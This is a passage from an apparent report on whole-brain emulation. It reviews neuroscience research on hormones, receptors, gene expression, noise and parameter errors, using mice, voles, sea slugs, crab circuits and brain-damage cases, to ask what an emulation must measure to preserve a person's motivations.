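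Ammari, Monaca and colleagues traced this pathway in mice in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023). Most wild females that have never been pregnant kill pups. Virgin laboratory females are gentler and often look after pups, but pregnancy makes them much keener to do so. Virgin females took about eight minutes on average to carry a pup back to the nest, while females in late pregnancy took 40 seconds.

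Females that first met pups in late pregnancy were also highly parental, while females without ovaries did not become more parental despite repeated meetings with pups, so practice was not the reason for the improvement.

Parenting depends on the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus, where about a fifth of the neurons make the neuropeptide galanin. Most of these galanin neurons have receptors for both estradiol and progesterone. When the researchers deleted either receptor from these neurons alone, virgin mice behaved as before, but pregnancy no longer made the mice more parental, and their parenting was still impaired after they gave birth.

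Recordings from the galanin neurons showed that each hormone had its own effects, which lasted for different lengths of time.

| Change during pregnancy | Hormone responsible | After the birth |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire less when nothing is happening | Estradiol | Lasts for some days, gone after a month |
| Neurons respond more readily to input | Estradiol | Gone almost at once |
| Neurons have more spines and receive more excitatory signals | Progesterone | Still present after a month |

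In living mice, the galanin neurons also became better at distinguishing pups from other things. This improvement and most of the changes in behaviour remained a month after the birth, when hormone levels had returned to normal.

A scan of a mouse at that point would show the added spines, so nobody would need to know how much progesterone she had produced while pregnant. The same may be true of the former drinker's love for her son, since a scan would show whatever her hormones did to her synapses before he was born. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* reports that changes in mothers' grey matter volume follow their hormone levels and correlate with how responsive the mothers are to infants, though such measurements are far too coarse to show synapses.

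A mouse scanned in late pregnancy would be harder to emulate. A wiring scan would show the new spines but miss estradiol's effects on firing, which probably depend on ion channels. If the emulation used standard channels for the galanin neurons, it would start with only part of the change. Without any hormones, it would also stay as it was on the day of the scan, while the real mouse's neurons would have kept changing.

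The rules for such changes may be fairly simple. Deleting the receptor for either estradiol or progesterone removed only that hormone's effects, so a modeller could perhaps treat the two hormones separately. The rules would have to differ between cell types, however, because neighbouring neurons without galanin did not change in the same way. Ammari and colleagues also expect other pregnancy hormones, such as prolactin, to act on the galanin neurons.

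Experience can also make a mouse parental, since virgins that live with pups for long enough start to look after them. An emulated woman who adopted a child might therefore become attached through experience even if her emulation included no pregnancy hormones.

### Men whose testosterone is suppressed

Doctors treat advanced prostate cancer by suppressing testosterone. The usual drugs overstimulate the pituitary, a gland just below the brain, until it stops responding to the brain's signals and stops signaling the testes to make testosterone. *The role of testosterone, the androgen receptor, and hypothalamic-pituitary–gonadal axis in depression* reports that this lowers blood testosterone by up to 97%. *Quality of Life and Sexual Health in the Aging of PCa Survivors* reports that about half of men with prostate cancer have the treatment at some time, and that most of them continue for at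 least two or three years.

The same review lists loss of sexual interest, erectile dysfunction, tiredness, depression and loss of vigour among the treatment's effects. The loss of sexual interest is the clearest case of a hormone changing what people want, although illness and worry could account for some of it.

The effects on mood are harder to interpret. Chung, Kao and colleagues (2017), in *Patients receiving androgen deprivation therapy for prostate cancer have an increased risk*, linked the treatment to depression. *Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* describes patients who became irritable, tense or anxious, and a Swedish study in which suicide was relatively more common among men who had only hormone treatment than among those who had surgery or radiation. It also cites Nowakowska and colleagues, who found a much higher risk of depression in men on newer, more potent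 drugs than in men on older drugs or none. But doctors use hormone treatment when cancer has spread or returned, so these men may have had more reason to despair. Some also felt they had lost their masculinity, a reaction to the treatment's effects rather than a direct effect of testosterone on the brain.

These reviews describe no change in a man's principles or in whom he loves. A patient who no longer feels desire can remain devoted to his wife and regret the loss for her sake as well as his own. The decision to continue treatment is some evidence that considered values persist. A man who takes the drug for three years is acting on his wish to live, even though the drug takes away a drive he may still value.

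This evidence is limited because doctors do not routinely measure values, so lists of side effects could omit changes in them. Depression can also weaken a person's will to act on values they still hold. An emulation without testosterone might describe the original man's commitments accurately but do less to act on them.

Cancer treatment that suppresses testosterone shows what would happen if an emulation left the hormone out. The treatment lowers a man's level below 20 nanograms per decilitre, while doctors diagnose a deficiency below roughly 280 to 300. Emulating a healthy man with the average healthy level instead of his own would usually be a much smaller error, and a blood test before the scan could remove most of it.

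Restoring the right hormone level later might not undo every effect. *Adverse Effects of Androgen Deprivation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* reports that the treatment's effects on thinking appear almost immediately and usually seem reversible, but some patients had only partly recovered after a year. A small study of 18 men found no such impairment.

### Adding a receptor to a vole

Unlike the general drive that testosterone affects, attachment is directed at a particular individual. The best experiments on its chemistry come from voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while the closely related meadow voles live alone and mate with many partners. Male prairie voles have many more of one type of receptor for the neuropeptide vasopressin than male meadow voles do in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system.

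Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004), in *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, used a virus to add the prairie vole's gene for this receptor to the ventral pallidum of adult male meadow voles. The treated animals had about three times as many receptors as the controls, similar to the level in prairie voles. Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then had three hours to choose between her and a stranger.

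All 11 treated males spent more time huddled against their partner than against the stranger, compared with 12 of the 20 controls. If the gene had no effect, the chance that all 11 treated males would be among the 23 of 31 voles that preferred their partner is about 1 in 60. The treated voles spent no more time than the controls with the stranger, so they had not just become more sociable.

The males lost this preference if they received a drug that blocks D2 dopamine receptors before they met the female, and the drug has the same effect in prairie voles. The added receptors therefore seem to work through a reward circuit that meadow voles already have. Lim and colleagues suggest that vasopressin helps associate the pleasure of mating with the partner's smell. The males approached pups sooner, but by most measures they did not become better fathers.

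The researchers treated the voles as adults, so the animals' wiring had presumably already developed much like that of the controls. An emulator who gave a treated vole the receptor numbers of an average meadow vole would probably get its pair bonding wrong. This is stronger evidence for measuring receptors than the drug studies, because the difference was in the receptors themselves and could have lasted.

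However, the treatment raised receptor levels above meadow voles' natural range, so it does not show how much ordinary differences matter. Some untreated males also preferred their partners, though none was among the five with the strongest bonds.

A genome sequence might help with such differences. The part of the gene that encodes the receptor is more than 99% the same across vole species, but a nearby stretch of repetitive DNA differs and influences which brain regions make the receptor. The length of this stretch changes easily from one generation to the next, so it might also explain differences between individuals of the same species. People have similar variants. Researchers could read them from a blood sample, but would still have to learn how each variant affects the number of receptors in each region.

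### Taking a receptor away

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred three lines of prairie vole that lacked a working receptor for oxytocin, a neuropeptide related to vasopressin, and the animals still bonded. The experiments on vasopressin might suggest that voles need the right receptors to bond, and drugs that block the oxytocin receptor do prevent prairie voles from forming a preference for a partner.

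After a week together, males and females of all three lines huddled with their partners about as much as ordinary voles did. Most also attacked strangers of the opposite sex, although males of one line did not clearly treat strangers worse than partners. Mothers without the receptor gene gave birth and nursed, which mice without it cannot do successfully, but fewer of their young survived, and the survivors weighed less.

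Berendzen and colleagues offer several explanations for the conflict with earlier work. The drugs may have affected receptors other than the one they were meant to block. Oxytocin can also act on the vasopressin receptor, which the voles still had. Or the voles' brains may have compensated as they grew up without the oxytocin receptor. The researchers found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but could not rule out subtler adjustments.

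A later study from the same laboratory, *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the receptor affects bonding in ways the first tests missed. Females without the receptor preferred their partner after only six hours, as ordinary females did. After five days, all 10 ordinary males strongly preferred their partner, but only five of the nine males without the receptor did, and three others strongly preferred the stranger. Long and colleagues propose that oxytocin speeds up bonding and makes it more reliable, which would explain why blocking it can prevent a preference from forming in a short experiment. The size of the effect on fidelity is uncertain because the study tested so few males.

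A molecule can change a motivation without being necessary for it. Adding a vasopressin receptor gave solitary male voles a preference for one female, yet prairie voles can bond without the oxytocin receptor. Attachment seems to rely on several mechanisms, and a brain can still form bonds when one of them is missing.

An emulation may still need oxytocin even though voles born without its receptor can bond. Those voles grew up without the receptor, so their brains had time to develop other ways of bonding. An emulation copies an adult brain that developed with the receptor in place. Leaving it out of the model is more like giving an adult animal a blocking drug, and experimenters have seen bonding fail in animals given such drugs. The same reasoning applies to any gene that animals appear to manage without from birth.

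Most of these experiments also test whether a vole forms a new bond. A long-married man's attachment to his wife may depend more on his synapses and less on oxytocin than it did at the start. If so, an emulation of him with the wrong receptors might still love the people he loved but find it hard to love anyone new.

### Could memory be inside the cell?

On the standard view, gene expression matters to memory because it helps change synapses. The Transmitter describes one version, in which learning alters which genes a neuron uses and the resulting proteins strengthen particular connections. A few researchers think cells also store memories internally. Byrnes raised this possibility as a reason to understand brain functions before copying them.

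The psychologist Randy Gallistel argues that a brain must store quantities, such as the interval between two events, in a form it can later calculate with. He thinks molecules inside neurons are better suited to this than the strengths of synapses. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist, has proposed a compromise in which these molecules hold a general model of how the world works, while synapses hold what the brain needs to interpret its present situation. The neurobiologist David Glanzman has looked for molecular storage in *Aplysia*, a large sea slug with about 20,000 neurons.

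The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon, a fleshy tube, when something touches it. After electric shocks to the tail, it keeps the siphon in for much longer. This change, called sensitisation, can last for days. Glanzman's laboratory had already found that a slug could regain this memory after researchers disrupted it, which suggested that something other than the altered synapses had survived.

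Bédécarrats, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, tried to use RNA to transfer this memory between animals. Cells make RNA from their genes, and it can also affect which genes they use.

1. They shocked a group of slugs on two consecutive days. A day later, a light touch made these slugs withdraw the siphon for an average of 56 seconds, compared with about one second in untrained slugs.
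2. They extracted RNA from the nervous systems of both groups.
3. They injected seven new slugs with RNA from trained animals and seven with RNA from untrained animals.
4. After another 24 hours, they touched each slug's siphon. The person measuring the response did not know which treatment the slug had received.

Slugs that received RNA from trained animals withdrew the siphon for 38 seconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the others. The effect disappeared when the researchers also gave slugs a drug that blocks DNA methylation, the addition of small chemical tags that help regulate genes. The seven slugs given this drug withdrew the siphon for only 1.4 seconds.

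RNA from trained slugs also affected neurons in a dish. Sensory neurons became more excitable, firing 57% more spikes than before in response to the same current, while motor neurons showed no clear change. This matches what happens in slugs after training. The synapses between the two kinds of neuron did not grow significantly stronger on average, although 5 of the 32 treated with the RNA strengthened by more than 150%.

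Abraham and colleagues call this the strongest challenge so far to the idea that synapses store memory, but Glanzman co-wrote both papers. Carney (2018) is more cautious, calling the result a "memory-like behavioral effect" in *An Emerging Role for RNA in a Memory-Like Behavioral Effect in Aplysia*.

There are good reasons for caution. In the 1960s, several laboratories reported that they had transferred memories by injecting RNA, but many others failed to repeat their results. The groups in the new experiment were small, and Bédécarrats and colleagues did not know which RNA was responsible or how it got into neurons. The control RNA came from slugs that had received no shocks, so the effect could reflect a general chemical response to stress or injury rather than a stored memory.

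Sensitisation is also an unusually simple kind of memory. The slug becomes jumpier, but it does not learn that one thing predicts another. Injected RNA spreads through the body and carries no information about which synapses to change, so it is hard to see how it could transfer a memory as specific as that of a face or a promise. It might instead trigger ordinary changes, possibly including stronger synapses, in whichever cells respond to it.

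How excitable neurons are matters for motivation. If experience can make neurons more excitable without much changing their average connections, a wiring scan could fail to capture part of a person's temperament, even if synapses hold all of that person's specific memories.

Copying that change might not require copying the RNA. Bédécarrats and colleagues suggest that the sensory neurons became more excitable because a potassium current grew weaker. An emulator who measured that current, or the channels that carry it, could reproduce the slug's jumpiness at level 5. The RNA or the tags on the DNA would matter later, when the cell had to replace its channels with the right number of new ones.

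### Reading gene expression once

One way researchers can use gene expression in an emulation is to measure it once, at the time of the scan, as a clue to each cell's type. The genes a neuron expresses may indicate which transmitter it releases, which receptors it makes and how it is likely to respond. The researchers would then choose suitable settings for that cell and run a level 5 model in which no gene switches on or off. Even supporters of the wiring view could accept this measurement.

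The other way is to let gene expression keep changing as the emulation runs, as a level 7 model would do in every cell.

The measurements alone would be manageable to store. At 10 bits for each of 20,000 protein-coding genes in each of 86 billion neurons, a full record would take about 2 petabytes, roughly as much as a record of the synapses. If memories were also stored in the chemical tags along each cell's DNA, the record could be much larger, and researchers would need a way to read those tags in every neuron of a preserved brain.

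Simulating gene activity might also require less computation than estimated for level 7, if the emulation updated it slowly. Recalculating each gene's activity once a minute would take about 29 trillion updates a second across the brain. Updating 170 trillion synapses a thousand times a second takes about 6,000 times as many. Each gene update could therefore be much more complicated than a synapse update and still add little to the total.

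This saving depends on scale separation, because it requires short rules that predict how a gene's activity will change. Ammari and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, since two hormones had distinct and fairly orderly effects on one type of neuron. But researchers lack such rules for most genes in most cells. They would probably begin with the few genes whose products clearly affect motivation, such as those for hormone and dopamine receptors, and hold the activity of the rest constant.

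An emulation run for an afternoon could probably hold hormone levels and gene expression constant, except perhaps when forming lasting memories. Over years, it would need changing gene expression, or some substitute, to respond to stress, learning and age as the original would have.

### A body for the brain

If hormones affect what people want, an emulation needs something to produce them. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed an emulation would need models of only the brain and some parts of the body. The body's chemical signals reach the brain through the blood. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that the human body contains about 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules that such a model might have to track, most of which do not change from second to second.

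If a computer tracked 2,500 molecules in each of a thousand parts of the body and updated each one every second, it would make 2.5 million updates a second, which is negligible compared with the computation needed for the synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate of 650,000 interactions between proteins, which would add much more computation if the model needed them. They thought a fully simulated set of muscles would need about 100 trillion operations a second, still a small part of the total. Simulating the body should therefore not be what makes emulation computationally infeasible.

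A body model that takes little computation can still be inaccurate. The brain and glands control each other; one treatment for prostate cancer, for example, interrupts the brain's signals to the testes. An emulated brain would send the same signals to a virtual body, which would have to release the right amount of testosterone in response. If it released too little, the emulated man could lose his sexual desire even if his brain had been copied perfectly. Blood tests over several weeks could show how his own glands usually behaved.

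Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an adequate body, which gives the brain enough of the right signals to function, from a convincing one, which feels much like the original. They expected the first emulations to need only an adequate body, and thought simple models of nutrients and hormones could produce realistic responses to hunger and eating. They note that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental problems within days. An emulation may need convincing hormones to preserve the person's wants, even while its skin is only adequate.

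Some philosophers and psychologists argue that the mind is embodied, meaning that thinking and wanting depend on a continuous exchange between the brain, the body and the surroundings. When people are afraid, their hearts pound and their stomachs tighten, and the brain's response to these sensations is part of what makes them want to run. If they are right, emulating the brain alone would not reproduce the whole person.

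This is a good objection to running a brain with no body, but it is much weaker against Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, which connects the brain to a simulated or robotic body in an environment. Nearly all information about the body reaches the brain through nerves or the blood. If a virtual body sends the same signals at the same times, the emulated brain should respond as the original would. For example, a pounding virtual heart can add to its fear.

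Defenders of the embodied mind can reply that bodies differ as much as brains do. One person's heart may race at a mild insult while another's barely changes, and a standard virtual body would give both the same reaction. These differences are a reason to measure the body carefully before the scan, perhaps by recording how the person's pulse and hormones respond to stress, but they don't show that a model body could never be good enough.

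Others hold that only a living thing that must keep itself alive can truly need anything. Like the dispute over Mandelbaum's feelingless upload, this one is about whether the emulation's wants are real, not how it will behave. But the choice of body does affect behavior. An emulation whose owners gave it a body that never grew hungry or tired would stop wanting food and rest, and some of the values the person had built around meals and leisure might slowly lose their purpose.

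### What to measure, and what to keep running

| Ingredient | Measure it in this person? | Would a generic value do? | Must it keep changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormone levels | Yes, with blood tests | Often, if the person's levels were ordinary | Yes, over minutes to months |
| How each type of cell responds to a hormone | Probably not | Probably | The rules can stay the same |
| Past effects of hormones on synapses | Yes, and a wiring scan can do it | No | Yes, as all synapses do |
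| Receptors for vasopressin and oxytocin | Probably, in circuits for attachment | Unknown in people | Yes, but probably slowly |
| Gene expression as a clue to cell type | Yes, where shape and wiring leave doubt | Yes, for how each type behaves | No |
| Gene expression as a cause of later changes | Perhaps, if a person's history has altered it | Probably, for the rules | Yes, for anything beyond a short run |
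| Memories in RNA or on DNA, if they exist | Yes | No | Yes |
| The rest of the body | Yes, for how it reacts to stress and effort | For most organs | Yes |

Several of these measurements are cheap, but they have to be made while the person is well. Illness and its treatment can drastically alter hormone levels, so blood taken on the day of a terminally ill patient's scan could be a poor guide to how that person used to be. Tests from years earlier, together with a genome sequence and a record of the person's medicines, might be a better guide.

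## Do small errors stay small? How circuits and people respond to wrong parameters

Researchers would get some values wrong however carefully they measured a brain. Software would miss some synapses and estimate the strength of others incorrectly, and generic values would not suit every cell. An emulation would start with these errors, and learning could add more. Whether the emulated person still wanted what the original wanted would depend partly on whether brains dampen small errors or magnify them.

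### An error smaller than the brain's own noise

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states can lead to quite different outcomes. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so an emulation of a whole brain could not match the original spike for spike for long. But brains work despite their own noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that an emulation will stay within the range expected of the original if its errors are smaller than that noise.

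An experiment on rats suggests how large that noise is. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from neurons in the part of the cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it contacts. If each of those had the same effect, there would be 784 more at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Total activity does not grow like this in a healthy brain, but which neurons fire, and when, soon changes.

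London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to what the rat is sensing. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, because exact spike timing would be too unreliable. An emulation could therefore get the timing of most spikes wrong and still carry the right signals, and an error that randomly shifted a neuron's voltage by a tenth of a millivolt would be negligible compared with the existing variation.

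A detailed simulation of rat cortex supports this. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, modelled 31,346 neurons and 36 million synapses. They saved the state of the simulation and restarted it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in unrelated runs. When they removed the randomness and added a single spike to one run, the runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made the runs diverge.

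Yet when the simulated circuit received input like that from the senses, its neurons spiked reliably, with millisecond precision. A circuit can therefore respond consistently to the world even when its background activity is chaotic.

Some neurons fire so consistently that an error could stand out in them even if noise would hide it elsewhere. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015) describes cells that fire more than 70% of their spikes in time with a touch. The number of spikes per touch varied only slightly more than the theoretical minimum.

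The noise standard is also too lenient for motivation. Noise averages out over time, but a parameter error persists. Suppose the woman who stopped drinking has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in on any evening, and a small error raises this to 1 in 1,000 in her emulation. On any single evening, the emulation would do only things that she might also have done. But over ten years, she has about a 31% chance of drinking at least once, while her emulation has about a 97% chance. An emulation can preserve a lasting tendency only if its errors are small compared with the noise that remains after years of averaging.

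### Random errors and consistent bias

A neuron adds up signals from thousands of synapses. Suppose it has 10,000 excitatory synapses of equal strength, and a scan misjudges each by about 30%, too high as often as too low. Most of the errors cancel, and the typical error in the total is only

30% / √10,000 = 0.3%

If the scan instead underestimates every synapse by 5%, the errors don't cancel, so the total is 5% too low even though each estimate is six times as accurate as before.

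Bias does more harm when excitation and inhibition nearly balance, as they do in much of the cortex. The table shows a neuron with 10,000 excitatory and 10,000 inhibitory synapses.

| | Excitation | Inhibition | Net input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original neuron | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Random errors of 30% in every synapse | 100 ± 0.3 | 90 ± 0.3 | 10 ± 0.4 |
| All excitatory synapses 5% too weak | 95 | 90 | 5 |

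The 5% bias halves the neuron's net input, while the much larger random errors change it by about 4%.

Nolte and colleagues' simulation shows how one biased value can affect a whole circuit. The concentration of calcium in the fluid around neurons determines how readily synapses release transmitter. Changing that concentration could switch the simulated neurons from firing largely independently to firing together. A dopamine agonist causes a similar bias in living people, because it acts on the same kinds of receptor throughout the brain.

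Once found, a bias is easier to correct than random errors. Someone building an emulation who learned that every excitatory synapse was 5% too weak could correct them all by changing one number.

### Missed synapses and coarse time steps

Charl Linssen and Randal Koene work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. Their 2025 paper, *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describes errors that could enter at each stage of building an emulation, such as missing synapses. When researchers manually checked part of the reconstruction of a larval fly's brain, they found signs that the software had left some out.

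If software missed 1% of the 170 trillion synapses in a human brain, the emulation would lack 1.7 trillion of them. Each neuron would lose about 1% of its input if the omissions were spread evenly, and strengthening the remaining synapses by 1% would roughly make up for it. But if the software missed inhibitory synapses more often than excitatory ones, the emulated brain would be too excitable.

Strengthening other synapses would not restore information that only the missing ones held. Linssen and Koene warn that omissions could erase or distort memories, much as amnesia can affect memories of events before an injury. The same could happen to a learned preference, such as an aversion to a food or a fondness for a place.

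Errors can also come from simplifying each neuron. Detailed models divide a neuron into up to several thousand compartments and calculate the voltage in each. Merging compartments saves computing power, and Linssen and Koene report that the errors grow gradually as the number of compartments falls. There is no established rule for how many are enough.

A computer also has to advance an emulation in time steps. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of computing power assume 1,000 steps a second at level 4 and 10,000 at level 5. If two neurons in the original brain fire 0.3 milliseconds apart, an emulation with one-millisecond steps may make them fire simultaneously. Their spikes would then reach a third neuron together and be more likely to make it fire. According to Linssen and Koene, steps that are too long can create this false synchrony, which gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

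Halving the length of a time step typically doubles the computation, so whoever pays for the computers has a reason to keep the steps long. But engineers can easily find the error that long steps cause by rerunning the emulation with shorter ones and seeing whether its activity changes. They don't need any record of the original person to do this.

Rounding errors are less worrying. A computer that uses 8 bits for a synapse's strength can store 256 values, so the rounding error is at most about 0.2% of the full range. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that emulators could fairly easily keep such errors below the noise from unreliable synapses. Nolte and colleagues note that in living cortex, a signal between certain neurons may have only about a 10% chance of releasing transmitter at a given synapse.

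### Twenty million stomach circuits

Research on the nerve cells that control the stomachs of crabs and lobsters suggests that a circuit can work with many different sets of parameter values, although this report has so far treated each parameter as having one right value.

In the faster of the stomach's two rhythms, three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes, always in the same order. In lobsters, a cycle takes about 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of the circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They chose five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving cell. They then ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

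Bursts came in the right order in 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length, in recordings from 99 lobsters. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15.

The successful circuits had very different parameters. In one pair with almost identical rhythms, every value the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the tested range, but the seventh almost always had to be weak, as it is in real animals. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a newer set of simplified models with closely matched rhythms, in which seven of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their permitted range.

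Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported that real animals also differ two- to sixfold in many of the parameters that matter to this circuit, and concluded that each animal has found its own "good enough" solution. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models can show how real circuits are built. Prinz and colleagues had themselves said that fewer combinations might succeed if the circuits also had to work under neuromodulation.

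Nearly 98% of the combinations failed the stricter test, so a circuit will not work with just any values. The values have to suit one another. For example, a circuit might work only if the strengths of two of its parts multiply to about 12. One animal might have strengths of 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. Averaging these gives 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, so the average circuit fails even though both animals' circuits work.

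The scanned person's synapses might not suit generic cell properties, which is a serious problem for the view that wiring and cell types are enough. Prinz and colleagues give examples of circuits with identical synapses but different neurons that behaved very differently. In some, one or more neurons never burst, and in another the bursts came in the wrong order.

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) compares the two kinds of error directly in 100 models of the stomach circuit, which have similar rhythms but widely different parameters. The researchers randomly changed either the seven synapses or the 27 currents that flow through the cells' membranes, by up to 100%. In all 100 models, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the membrane currents. A wiring scan therefore measures the synapses, where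 this circuit tolerates errors best, but the more sensitive membrane currents still have to be guessed.

Part of the difference may be because the researchers changed more membrane currents than synapses at once. But when they varied only two values at a time in two of the models, the rhythm still generally withstood larger errors in the synapses than in the membrane currents. Every synapse in this circuit is inhibitory, and the researchers caution that synapses might matter more in circuits dominated by excitation. Nobody has yet done the same test on a model of the cortex or hippocampus.

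Circuits can also correct some errors by themselves. When a crab's stomach neurons lose their usual supply of neuromodulators, the circuit at first copes less well with temperature changes. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* (2023) reports that the circuit's activity returns almost to normal within about a day. An emulation with the right update rules might similarly correct some of its initial errors. However, the rules would have to restore the original person's level of anxiety or craving, and a brain could function well at many other levels.

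### Circuits that fail only under stress

Two circuits that look alike in ordinary conditions can respond very differently to a disturbance. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) calls such hidden differences "cryptic".

Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, removed the stomach circuits from 15 crabs and bathed them in solutions ranging from pH 5.5 (acidic) to pH 10.4 (strongly alkaline). The rhythms generally stayed stable between pH 6.1 and 8.8. This surprised the researchers, because acidity in that range can weaken individual membrane currents by as much as 60%. Outside that range, the circuits' responses varied from animal to animal. At pH 5.5, some kept a normal rhythm, while others became weak or fell silent.

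Heat has a similar effect. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* (Rinberg, Taylor and Marder, 2013) examines the cells that set the rhythm's pace. These cells behaved predictably at moderate temperatures, but above 23°C some sped up, some slowed down, and many stopped. Those that stopped apparently did so in two different ways.

The most useful experiment for emulation combined changes in temperature and pH. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, kept crab circuits in normal, acidic or alkaline solution and warmed them in steps from 11°C. In all three groups, the bursts came in the right order and with the same relative timing until the solutions became quite warm. At 23°C, all 15 circuits in normal solution still had a strong, regular rhythm at least 95% of the time, but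 two of the eight in acid and two of the six in alkali did not. On average, the circuits in acid or alkali broke down at significantly lower temperatures than those in normal solution.

A researcher who tested these circuits only in the cold, and checked only the order and timing of their bursts, would have found nothing wrong. Counting the spikes in each burst would have given a partial warning, because one neuron fired fewer of them in the alkaline solution even at 11°C. The acidic solution produced no such sign.

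Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, offer a likely explanation for hidden weaknesses. In their models, the rhythm continued as the temperature changed, but the importance of each membrane current producing it gradually changed. A current that contributes little in the cold may become essential in the heat. If a modeller sets that current wrongly, the mistake will have little effect until the circuit warms up.

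Errors in an emulated person could go unnoticed in the same way. Emergencies, grief and exhaustion change the brain's mixture of hormones and neuromodulators, so parameters that matter little on a quiet day become more important. The emulated mother might do her job well, chat normally with her family and score the same as the original on a personality test, even if her receptors for stress hormones were wrong. The first sign of the error might come on the night her son went missing. She might also cope with grief or lack of sleep alone, but not with both together.

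People break down under stress too, so an emulation need not cope with everything. It should break down in roughly the same circumstances as the original person would, and in a similar way.

The stomach circuit is a limited guide to motivation. Crabs need its rhythm to digest food properly, so natural selection has favoured circuits that maintain it. There has been no comparable selection pressure to keep one person's ambition or jealousy at a particular level.

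### What brain damage changes

Brain damage is a much larger error than careful emulators would make, but it shows which parts of a person can fail separately.

In 1848, an explosion drove an iron bar through the front of the brain of Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman. Gage survived with his memory and most of his abilities, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that he had become impulsive and disrespectful, and that his friends considered him "no longer Gage". The records are sparse, however. Gage also later spent several years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which suggests that he regained much of his self-control.

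Eslinger and Damasio described a better-documented patient, known as EVR, in 1985. Surgeons had removed tissue from the lower and inner parts of both his frontal lobes to treat a tumour. EVR still did very well on intelligence tests, but he could not keep a job, lost his savings in a reckless business venture and sometimes took hours to decide where to eat. When Saver and Damasio later gave him social and moral problems to discuss, he proposed sensible solutions, which showed that he still knew what a responsible person would do but no longer applied this knowledge in his own life.

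Frontotemporal dementia destroys cells mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes. In its most common form, people become apathetic, tactless or impulsive, lose sympathy for others, and often develop rituals or a craving for sweet food. In the early stages, their memory and sense of direction may stay fairly good. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with failing memory and much less change in how a person treats other people.

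Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, used these differences to find out which changes make families feel that a person has gone. They questioned relatives and carers of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly destroys control of the muscles. Frontotemporal dementia had the greatest effect on whether the patient still seemed to be the same person. Changes in moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, mattered most, while memory loss had no measurable effect. The more a patient's identity seemed to have changed, the more the relationship with the carer had suffered.

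The study makes Hayworth's emphasis on memory look doubtful, unless memory is defined as broadly as he defines it. An emulation could keep every memory of a marriage and still seem like a stranger to the husband because it was no longer kind. But the study measured what families perceived, and the patients' diseases were severe, so it does not show how small a loss of kindness a husband would notice.

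### Does competence fail more gracefully than motivation?

The patient EVR lost his judgement but kept his intelligence, and people with early frontotemporal dementia can become less sympathetic while their memories are preserved. Such cases suggest that small errors in an emulation might distort what a person wants without destroying their competence.

One reason to expect this is that people can usually see when a skill goes wrong. A clerk who misfiles a document eventually finds out and takes more care, but a man who loves his brother less than he used to gets no comparable feedback. The other is that skills may depend on far more cells than drives do. In the earlier calculation, random errors of 30% in 10,000 synapses left an error of 0.3% in the total. If a drive depended on only 100 equally important connections, the same errors would leave an error of 3%.

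But there is plenty of evidence that personality and motivation can survive brain damage and drugs that act on the brain. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, yet his intelligence and his manner with people changed little. A stroke can take away someone's speech and leave their attachments and ambitions intact. Alzheimer's disease eventually ruins competence, but Strohminger and Nichols's results suggest that it changes a patient's perceived identity less than frontotemporal dementia does. At any one time, most people on dopamine agonists have no compulsion.

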